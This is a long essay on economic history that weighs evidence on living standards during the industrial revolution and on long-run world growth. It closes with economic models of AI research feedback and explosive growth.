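Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to between 1760 and 1830. The economy grew surprisingly slowly in those years. In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley defended estimates that output per person grew about 0.2 percent a year up to 1800 and about 0.5 percent over the next three decades, roughly a third of what earlier scholars had believed. At 0.2 percent a year, income takes some 350 years to double. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were a small part of an economy in which most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and old-fashioned crafts. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in the same year that national averages hide how radically some regions and trades had changed. They were probably right, but their objection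 doesn't alter the finding that the average person saw little extra income.

Historians have long disputed whether English workers gained anything before 1850, and much of the disagreement depends on which wages and prices they use. The economic historian Robert Allen and his colleagues estimated that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) in London were perhaps slightly higher in 1870 than in 1730. They were substantially lower in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing. Gregory Clark is more optimistic about England, and estimates that workers in the 1860s earned about 50% more than workers a century earlier.

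Wages measure only part of people's welfare. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, describes work with Herman de Jong that combines English wages with life expectancy, working hours and inequality. Between 1760 and 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, but real wages fell and inequality grew. Between 1760 and 1850, annual working time rose from about 2,500 hours to 3,200, or from 48 to more than 61 hours a week without holidays. The combined measure falls by about 0.3 percent a year until 1800, then rises by about 0.7 percent a year until 1850. Over the 90 years, these rates compound to a gain of about a quarter for the average person. Health contributed more to the gain than wages did, although it stopped improving after 1800. The measure leaves out pollution, education and factory working conditions, but Gallardo Albarrán thinks that even with these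 included, drastic improvement would come only after 1850.

Army height records, like skeletons, do not give a fair sample of the population, so they are inconclusive evidence of how industrialisation affected health. They suggest that British men born around the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than men born a generation earlier, which would point to worse food or more disease in the growing towns. But the army relied on volunteers. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017), Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued that as civilian jobs improved, tall and healthy men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could get shorter while the population did not.

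In *The Hinge of Human History*, DeLong argues for moving the turning point to 1870. He cites John Stuart Mill, who still wrote in the 1871 edition of his textbook that it was "questionable if all the mechanical inventions yet made have lightened the day's toil" of anyone. DeLong thinks this was undoubtedly true of the world as a whole. Steam engines and spinning machines had made some people rich and supported a larger population, but they had spread slowly, and inventors mostly worked alone in one narrow trade. He credits the turning point to the submarine telegraph and the iron-hulled ocean steamship, which carried techniques and goods around the world, and to the industrial research laboratory, which made invention routine.

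DeLong's own income series, which Muehlhauser used, fits the later date. Of the five doublings in income since 1800, less than one had happened by 1850, a little over one came in the second half of the nineteenth century, and more than three came in the twentieth. The early machines still mattered, since an iron steamship needs a steam engine, and the steam engine took a century to improve. Muehlhauser explains the delay in a similar way. Industry took time to spread beyond Britain, and in each region it usually took decades more to improve most people's lives.

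### Why Britain, and why lives improved

Much of the literature on causes concerns why the machines appeared in Britain. Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there but would have lost money in most other places. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas in *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), arguing that eighteenth-century Britain had unusually many people who believed that science should be useful, and enough skilled craftsmen to turn their ideas into working devices. The two accounts are easier to combine than Allen and Mokyr's disagreements suggest, because prices can explain why someone wanted a labour-saving machine but not why anyone was able to invent it.

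Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), doubted that Britain had any great advantage in institutions or skill. He compared England with the lower Yangzi region of China and thought the two were about equally prosperous until well into the eighteenth century. In his account, England then escaped a shortage of land because it had conveniently located coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the work. Empire was therefore part of the cause of industrialisation, in his view.

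The sociologist Tibor Rutar dates the change earlier and attributes it mainly to institutions. In *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024), he cites figures in which English output per worker pulls ahead of most of continental Europe from about 1600. By then English farms averaged 72 acres, while Chinese farms were small and getting smaller. He thinks that farmers who had secure property and had to compete in a market were under constant pressure to raise productivity, unlike peasants who grew their own food. If he is right, part of what people credit to the steam engine had begun more than a century before James Watt improved it.

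None of these accounts alone explains why lives got longer. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston found that life expectancy at the same level of national income was considerably higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He attributed only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between those decades to higher incomes, and the rest to other factors, such as vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and sanitation. So a country could get most of the benefit without industrialising first.

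That finding is evidence against factories as the direct cause, but not against technology, since antibiotics are a technology and supplying a city with clean water takes pumps and iron pipes. It also takes a council willing to raise taxes to pay for them. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, cite historians who attribute Europe's better health to sanitation, housing and public health care, and say that socialist and other reform movements had to fight for these things.

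Sullivan and Hickel make the same argument about pay. Wages in north-western Europe only rose clearly above their fifteenth-century level in the 1880s, when unions and socialist parties were growing, and wages in most of the rest of Europe only did so after the Second World War. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), also argue that new technology enriches most people only when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share and employers use machines to create new jobs as well as to replace old ones. The timing fits, but productivity was rising in the same decades, so timing alone can't separate its effect from that of workers' bargaining power. Higher productivity must account for much of the rise, because by the 2000s, on Sullivan and Hickel's own figures, an unskilled European labourer's wage could buy 22 times what a family of four needs for bare subsistence,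 which no redistribution of what Europe produced in 1700 could have achieved.

### Was nearly everyone destitute before 1800?

Extreme poverty is the most disputed of the six measures. A chart that the psychologist Steven Pinker made famous in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) puts about 90 percent of humanity in extreme poverty before the nineteenth century, living on less than the equivalent of 1.90 dollars a day. Sullivan and Hickel reject its early figures. Few household surveys exist from before about 1980, so the economists behind the chart used GDP growth to estimate what poor people consumed. But GDP mostly counts goods that people sell. If a landowner fences off a forest and sells the timber, GDP rises even though the villagers who used to gather food and firewood there become poorer. GDP per person in India rose by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions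 of people and life expectancy fell by a fifth.

They prefer a measure that economic historians call the welfare ratio:

welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250) ÷ (yearly cost of basic goods for a family of four)

The basic goods are around 2,000 calories a day for each person, plus a little cloth, fuel and lighting. Suppose these goods cost a labourer's family 800 coins a year, and he earns 4 coins a day. The calculation assumes he works 250 days a year, so he earns 1,000 coins. The ratio of earnings to cost is then 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25, and the family can afford the goods. If he finds work on only 180 days, the ratio is 720 ÷ 800 = 0.9, and the family goes short unless someone else earns money or they grow some of their food. A ratio close to 1 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many days most people worked or what their gardens produced.

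By this measure, unskilled workers in European cities and much of Latin America appear to have stayed above the poverty line for most of the past 600 years. But in Mexico in the 1520s, just after the Spanish conquest, forced labourers received about 3 percent of what a family needed. Allen has also estimated poverty directly for a few places. His figures for extreme poverty are 20 to 30 percent in England in 1290, 5 to 10 percent in England in 1688, and 23 percent in the Indian region of Bihar in 1810, all far below 90 percent.

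Sullivan and Hickel argue that capitalism, which they date from around 1500, made people poorer. They point to falling wages and heights in Europe after that date, and to more frequent famine. Western Europe had 61 famine years in the seventeenth century, compared with 16 in the fifteenth.

Rutar agrees with them about the 90 percent but disagrees about capitalism. Wages were unusually high in the fifteenth century because the Black Death had killed so many workers that the survivors could demand more, and he thinks they were bound to fall as the population recovered. In *Poverty in Germany from the Black Death until the beginning of industrialization*, Alfani, Gierok and Schaff found that German poverty fell after the Black Death, rose in the sixteenth century, and fell again after the Thirty Years' War. This is consistent with Rutar's explanation, although they note that other explanations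 would fit too. London and Amsterdam, which Rutar counts among the few capitalist cities of the time, mostly escaped the fall in wages, and England and the Netherlands were the first countries to be free of famine.

He also brings in two cases that Sullivan and Hickel left out. Japanese labourers lived below the line throughout 1741–1865, and the country was closed to Western powers for nearly all of that time. In the Aztec Empire just before the conquest, about 51 percent of people were well below the line and another 43 percent were exactly on it. These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that extreme poverty was mainly a product of colonial disruption.

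The disagreement depends heavily on how each side defines capitalism. Sullivan and Hickel apply the term to every region that European trade and conquest had drawn in. Rutar identifies capitalism by steady growth in output per person, so his finding that living standards held up under it is less surprising. The turning-point argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because it concerns industrial technology and both sides date most lasting improvement to the industrial period.

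There is still no reliable worldwide figure for poverty in 1820. Moatsos priced basic goods country by country and estimated a rate of 76 percent. But his direct price data begin in 1924, and for the years before 1884 even extrapolated prices cover less than a quarter of the world's population. He gives every region's 1820 data the lowest of four quality grades. He, Hickel and Sullivan have since warned readers to treat the figures from before about 1980 with caution, because they too rely on GDP growth.

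Even recent poverty estimates depend on the method. Hickel and colleagues find that extreme poverty fell by less than 6 percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to about 17 percent, with a rise in the 1990s. Much of that rise comes from China, where the measured rate was 0.2 percent in 1990 and 68 percent in 1995. Those rates use official Chinese prices, and Moatsos has questioned whether people in 1990 could actually buy food at them. If they could not, China was much poorer in 1990 than the figures imply, and part of the measured rise did not happen.

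For step 2, the dispute affects the estimated starting point more than the estimated size of the change. Many labourers before industrialisation probably had just enough to live on in an ordinary year, with very little in reserve. That is better than permanent starvation but still very far below 22 times subsistence.

### What the gains cost

War-making capacity, one of Muehlhauser's six measures, rose with the others, though few people would call that a benefit. He considers the Second World War the deadliest event in history in absolute numbers. By his estimates, it killed 2.9 percent of the world's population in six years, while Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5 percent in 21 years. The yearly death rates were therefore almost equal, at a little under half a percent of humanity.

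No disaster since industrialisation has reversed the trend in living standards. The worst Muehlhauser found was the First World War followed by the influenza of 1918, which together killed about 4.1 percent of humanity. He guesses that losing around 15 percent within three decades might undo the gains. To get that figure, he multiplied 4.1 by four and rounded down, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has a better figure, because no industrial society has suffered a loss that large.

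Colonial violence is harder to count among the effects of industrialisation, because much of it came earlier. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests began in 1492, and Sullivan and Hickel write that slavery, massacres, land seizures and disease destroyed over 90 percent of the Indigenous population. Steam engines played no part in that, but industrial technology mattered much more in the nineteenth century, when gunboats, steamships and telegraph cables let European states rule distant countries cheaply. Opening India or the Philippines to world trade could raise both GDP and mortality. Rutar, who doesn't think capitalism was responsible, accepts that colonial rule was brutal and that it held back later development in most of the colonised world.

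This harm reduces the gains, but whether the gains required it is a separate question. Even if Pomeranz is right that Britain's early growth depended partly on land and forced labour overseas, that would not show that other countries needed colonies to industrialise later, and many industrialised without them. Hickel, in *A letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*, objects to how industrialisation was carried out but says that what it achieved deserves celebration.

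Animals may have suffered the greatest harm. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, about ten times as many as in 1961. Most are chickens, which typically live for about six weeks in crowded sheds and grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Technology made this possible fairly directly. Once farmers could add vitamin D to feed, chickens no longer needed sunlight, and antibiotics controlled disease among thousands of birds kept close together. Because of this harm to animals, Karnofsky concludes only that life got better for humans.

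How much this offsets the gains depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time. If a chicken's suffering has one hundredth the weight of a person's, the birds count as much as 250 million people living permanently in those sheds. At one tenth, they count as much as 2.5 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to choose the weight, and some people would set it at zero, but even a fairly modest weight makes it uncertain whether industrial technology improved welfare overall, though its effect would still be large.

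### If technology was necessary but not sufficient

Inventions had appeared in the ancient world without starting an industrial revolution. Muehlhauser mentions that Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine, and that another ancient inventor made a geared device that could add and subtract. He infers that several conditions had to be in place at once, and notes that historians disagree about which ones.

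If technology produced a change only in combination with something else, there is no good answer to what percentage of the change it caused. Suppose life expectancy rises by 20 years in towns that have both the engineering for clean water and a government willing to pay for it, but doesn't rise at all in towns with only one of the two. Removing either one would lose all 20 years, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them.

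A weaker version of step 2 still seems very likely, namely that technology was necessary for a change this large. Before industry, the best-documented improvements in ordinary people's incomes came after plagues, and they faded as the population recovered. No known society has reached a life expectancy of 70, or incomes thirty times those of 1800, without modern technology. Some poor countries have come close on health and kept extreme poverty very low through public services and price controls. This is strong evidence that policy matters, but these countries also had vaccines and antibiotics.

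The inference from a powerful new technology to an equally large change in how people live is much weaker. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as industrialisation also has to address other conditions, such as who will own the systems and whether governments will spread the benefits. They should also expect that the gains could be slow to arrive. On Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong's figures, the average person in England was worse off in 1800 than in 1760. Anyone who judged the new machines by that evidence would have badly underestimated them, so disappointing early results are weak evidence that a technology's eventual effects will be small.

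The role of institutions also bears on whether people can steer such a change. Union organisers, sanitary engineers and colonial officials affected who gained from industry and who suffered, which supports the phrase "for better or for worse" in step 3. But they did so over more than a century and in dozens of countries, and later people were able to revise much of what they decided. There is much less support for the idea that one generation settled the course of industrialisation at the start.

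## What ten thousand years of growth data show

Nobody can judge from industrialisation alone how often such changes happen, so several economists have looked for a pattern over a much longer period. They use gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. They agree that the world economy grows far faster now than it did ten thousand years ago, but disagree about whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps.

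### Estimating the output of the Stone Age

Nobody kept accounts in 10,000 BCE, so researchers estimate how many people were alive and multiply by an assumed income. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses 4 million people and 400 dollars a year each, in 1990 prices, which gives a world product of 1.6 billion dollars. The 400 dollars is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The 4 million comes from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. (The incomes of 90 to 200 dollars that Muehlhauser took from DeLong are lower largely because DeLong added an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000, to allow for new and better goods.)

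Maddison also estimated average income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He points out that this makes estimated average income fall during the century of the Black Death, even though survivors in Europe seem to have become richer.

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so errors in estimates of ancient output come mostly from errors in estimates of population. Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the numbers that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as Garfinkel could tell, they all derive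 from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Roodman's series implies the following average growth rates:

| Period | World product at start and end, in billions of 1990 dollars | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1.6 to 78 | 0.04% | 1,780 years |
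| 1 to 1500 | 78 to 274 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2019 | 16,009 to 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 years |

Growth clearly sped up after 1500. The apparent earlier speed-up in the first two rows depends almost entirely on the figure for the year 1. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for world population at that date. If there were 75 percent more people than McEvedy and Jones estimated, with the same income each, world product in the year 1 was 137 billion dollars. The doubling time was then about 1,560 years before that date and about 1,500 years after it, so growth hardly sped up. The evidence also allows for 75 percent fewer people, in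 which case the doubling time fell from about 2,770 years to about 390.

### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. The economist Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three of them to two million years of world product, and called them hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. A draft from May 2000 gives these doubling times:

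- 224,000 years for hunting
- 909 years for farming, which became the larger part of the economy around 4900 BCE
- 6.3 years for industry, which was due to become the larger part in 2020

In Hanson's interpretation, a new sector starts out very small inside the old economy and keeps growing at its own pace until it dominates. He combined the two with the formula

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is what the old mode contributes and y is what the new one contributes. If a is 1, the formula simply adds them. A higher a makes the switch more sudden and a lower a makes it more gradual. Hanson's estimate was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which makes sense because farmers took over land that hunters needed. For the switch to industry he got 0.094, perhaps because machines also helped farmers and freed their workers for other jobs.

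Hanson's simplest explanation for why people didn't adopt the faster mode earlier is that some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also looked for things that were growing at the modern rate before the economy as a whole was, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was taking around a century to double.

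Hanson guessed at what might come next by assuming that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. He used three earlier speed-ups, including the one from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. Dividing 6.3 years by the size of each speed-up gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

His estimates of when this would happen were less impressive. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Another version of the model, which adds four exponential terms, gave dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In the final abstract, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century.

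"Weakly" seems right, because the next jump need not resemble two or three earlier ones, and growth in the present mode has not matched the fitted model. The model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11.6 percent a year. Hanson knew that growth in 2000 was far below this and explained that the world was still in the middle of a long transition. But world product then took 19 years to double, so growth has not moved towards 11.6 percent. The four-term version ends with a more realistic doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra mode between about 1730 and 1903 that Hanson found hard to interpret.

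### Kremer and Roodman's continuous acceleration

Kremer's explanation, published in 1993, relies on a feedback between population and ideas, without separate growth modes. When someone invents a better plough, everyone who hears about it can use the idea without leaving less of it for others. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, and each invention is still worth as much to each person. More people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. This feedback leads to super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as output rises.

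A short formula describes this pattern:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows by the same percentage every year, whatever its size. If B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. Kremer used population figures going back to one million BCE as a stand-in for output, and his estimates of B were slightly above 1. Roodman used world product since 10,000 BCE and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

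With B at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.55), or about 68 percent, of the time that the last one took. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 68, the third 47, the fourth 32 and the fifth 22. That makes 269 years for five doublings. The times keep shrinking by the same proportion, so even an endless series of them has a finite total:

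100 × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.683) ≈ 315 years

Infinitely many doublings would take about 3.2 times as long as the first, so output would become infinite on a definite date.

Roodman's full model also includes random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that alter everything after them, so the same starting point can lead to very different histories. In one of the twenty histories he plotted, growth took off before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinite output was 2047. The probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. That probability assumes the formula is correct, so it doesn't measure how likely the formula is to fail.

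The date ranges from 2041 to 2073, depending on which figures he includes. When he reran the estimate with all the older figures lowered, the date moved only to 2050, and with all of them raised, only to 2043. However, that test shifts every older figure in the same direction, so it does not show whether the date would hold if a single figure, such as the one for the year 1, were badly wrong compared with the others.

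In a more demanding test, Roodman fitted the model to early data only and checked whether it could predict later output. When he used data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high compared with what the earlier data implied, and since 1990 it has been unusually low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, as believers in separate growth modes would expect. When he included the rough estimates back to one million BCE, the fitted model gave early humans a 98 percent chance of never taking off, so one set of parameters probably can't describe both the period before language and the period since farming.

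### A formula that reaches infinity

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a similar curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were joking about the date, but the curve fit the previous two thousand years well. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

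A formula that gives an infinite economy on some date must be false on that date and inaccurate for some time before it. To see roughly where Roodman's formula becomes inaccurate, suppose the doubling between 2000 and 2019 is the first in a series in which each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last. The 25th doubling would take less than a day. No factory can build a copy of itself in a day, and people need time to learn about an invention before they can use it. The formula leaves out these delays because they hardly mattered when a doubling took centuries.

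Delays alone would still allow the economy to become enormous before growth levelled off. Roodman notes that the formula also holds the rates of saving and investment fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in such an economy, and that it ignores the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity depletes to a related model, growth took off as before and then output crashed to almost nothing. He says this simulation isn't realistic either. He takes the infinities as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and might accelerate enormously or collapse.

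### Garfinkel's objections and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel accepts that growth rose a great deal around the time of the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. When he fitted a version of the formula to population figures up to 1700, his estimate of B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes both 0, which would mean no acceleration, and values close to Roodman's. Garfinkel doesn't trust the figures from before 1700, but even if they were accurate, they would fit both views.

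Garfinkel also examined studies that count radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate how many people lived in a region. These studies often show isolated surges at different times in different places, and usually link them to the start of intensive farming there. If many regions each surged once, at different times, the world total could appear to accelerate smoothly even though no single region did. He thought there was about a one in three chance that these datasets are useless for deciding the question.

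He takes seriously the alternative of a transition that lasted a few centuries. Farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind for energy, most people had no education, and organised research played virtually no part in growth. Industrial societies differ in all these ways, so he finds it plausible that they can grow faster. Part of the growth between 1500 and 1800 may also have come from the one-off introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas to Europe, Asia and Africa.

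The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in an exchange with Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up before 1500. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence, since growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period for which the data are better. He also objected that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so its fit to the data is less impressive. He suspected that researchers in the radiocarbon studies had dated the start of "intensive farming" from the population surge it was supposed to explain. Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know whether they had. He considers the two views about equally plausible.

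Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong thing. Much of Garfinkel's paper is about whether growth rose in proportion to output, which would mean that B is 1. But any B above 0 makes each doubling faster than the last, and so leads to infinite output at some finite date. This is correct, but the date depends heavily on B. If the doubling from 2000 to 2019 is again the first in the series, output becomes infinite around 2060 with a B of 0.55, but only after more than 500 years with a B of 0.05. In the second case, growth this century would look almost steady. Anyone forecasting this century therefore has to show that B is well above 0, and the unreliable ancient data make that harder.

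Roodman also conceded that acceleration may come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. He added that even then there would be no reason to rule out another, and cited Hanson's forecast. Karnofsky agrees. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration, and says that his case for the most important century would survive without it, though somewhat weakened. He sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess.

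### Slower growth since the 1970s

Neither Hanson's industrial mode nor Roodman's curve fits the past half century well. World product grew by 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and by 3.4 percent a year from then until 2019. With Roodman's fitted values, the formula implies a growth rate for 2019 of

0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percent a year. The actual average since 2000 was 3.7 percent.

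Falling fertility is one reason for the slowdown. Women worldwide had about 5 children on average in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer's explanation depends on societies turning extra output into extra people. Richer societies no longer do this, so part of the feedback between people and ideas has weakened or broken. (AI systems that could do research might replace the missing inventors, which is one reason economists have modelled them.) But fewer births account for only about a third of the fall in world growth after 1973. The rest came from slower growth in income per person, which dropped from about 2.9 percent a year to 1.9.

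The countries with the most advanced technology show no acceleration either. Their income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, and if anything growth has slowed recently, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In the United States, income per person has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Much of the recent growth in world output came from poorer countries such as China adopting methods already in use elsewhere, which they can do only until they catch up. With population growth also slowing, Roodman thinks a reasonable conventional forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

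The slowdown since 1973 may be a pause. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation, and his own series contains a long one. World product doubled in about 480 years before 500 BCE, then took an average of about 770 years per doubling until 1500. Output grew about sixfold during that slower period, compared with between four and five times since 1973, so the modern slowdown is not yet longer than the ancient one when measured in doublings. This mildly supports the idea of a pause, but it relies on the figures that Garfinkel distrusts, and half a century of good data should carry some weight against them. Anyone who believed in continuous acceleration in 1973 should be less confident in it now, though the slowdown doesn't show that growth will never speed up again.

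### Why present growth cannot last

Karnofsky has another argument that needs no ancient data at all. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he argues that the growth people now regard as normal can't continue for more than several thousand years, so it must eventually speed up and hit limits, slow down or end in collapse. MacAskill makes a similar calculation with growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, which runs as follows:

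1. At 2 percent a year, output doubles about every 35 years. Over 10,000 years it would grow by a factor of 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86.
2. Nothing travels faster than light, so in that time people could reach only the matter within 10,000 light years of Earth, which contains fewer than 10^67 atoms.
3. Each of those atoms would therefore have to support at least 10^86 ÷ 10^67 = 10^19 times as much output as the whole world produces today.

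The arithmetic is correct. It is less obvious that output needs atoms in this way, because economists measure output by what people will pay, and a better song or medicine can be worth more without using more material. But for growth to continue, people would have to keep doubling the value they get from the same atoms every 35 years, long after a single atom was worth more than today's entire economy. The argument holds as long as there is some limit to this doubling, and it is hard to deny that there is one.

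Slower growth would only postpone the problem. At 1 percent a year, output would take about 20,000 years to grow by the same factor. People could reach more matter in the extra time, but the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that.

So the present era is unusual. World product first grew by 2 percent a year for several decades in a row after 1870. If growth at that rate can last at most another 10,000 years, the whole fast period will be short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, and tiny compared with the billions of years longtermists consider. This is a good answer to anyone who treats steady growth as normal and demands extraordinary evidence for any departure from it. Karnofsky uses the longer history of growth for the same purpose, and thinks another explosion is plausible whether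 past growth accelerated continuously or moved through a series of modes.

However, the calculation doesn't show that an explosion is more likely than the alternatives. Within the limit on atoms, growth could fall by a tenth of a percentage point each century and fade away over two thousand years without anyone noticing a turning point. It could also stop within decades as populations shrink, or accelerate and reach physical limits before 2100. Because the limit is up to 10,000 years away, ordinary growth could continue for almost a hundred more centuries, each as unusual as this one. Whether people who live during fast growth have more influence over the long-run future than others is a separate question.

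## Economic models of machines that do the work and the research

Kremer's feedback between people and ideas weakened once richer societies began having fewer children. Several economists have since asked what would happen if machines took the place of the missing people. Most of their models imply that growth would speed up enormously if machines could do everything that workers and researchers do. The dispute is mostly about whether machines could do all of it, and how much growth would be limited by a few tasks that still needed people.

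### How the loop broke, and what might restore it

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates the break in Kremer's loop to about 1880. After that, extra output still bought more machines, but it no longer led to more people. Machines alone could not keep growth accelerating, because one machinist gains little from an eleventh lathe. Growth in the richest countries became steady, as a rising number of researchers made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

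If AI systems could do people's work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Those ideas would raise output again, creating a feedback loop.

Davidson found that models built to explain only the recent period of steady growth also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour, because machines can then build and run more machines. So the argument for explosive growth doesn't depend entirely on the ancient data that Garfinkel distrusts.

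### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Many of these models share an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.
- λ allows for duplicated effort, and is usually at most 1. If it is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast.
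- β measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. Steady growth therefore takes more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

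Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes when AI systems are the researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. Then L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes

δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, each improvement makes the next one come sooner if the exponent λ is larger than β, and progress slows if β is larger. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. With β at 1.2, each takes about 15 percent more. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, so progress speeds up only when these returns are above 1.

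The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this doesn't follow. Even if AI did all the research, progress would slow if each improvement did more to make the next one harder to find than to help AI find it. But Ord notes that the equation behind this argument describes a growing workforce of equally able researchers. It leaves out the possibility that the researchers might also become cleverer, so it may understate what would happen.

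### Growth of 30 percent a year

Davidson defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, fast enough for the world economy to double in under three years. He compared his theory with the most comprehensive expert survey he could find on growth up to 2100. Every expert thought there was a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because few of the experts specialised in such long-term forecasts, and the survey had given them no information about advanced AI or about growth before 1900.

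He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. The theory he found most convincing implies both possibilities. Slower population growth means fewer new researchers and therefore slower economic growth, unless machines that can do research restart the feedback loop between research and growth.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against such growth. They report that Davidson tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI exists. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

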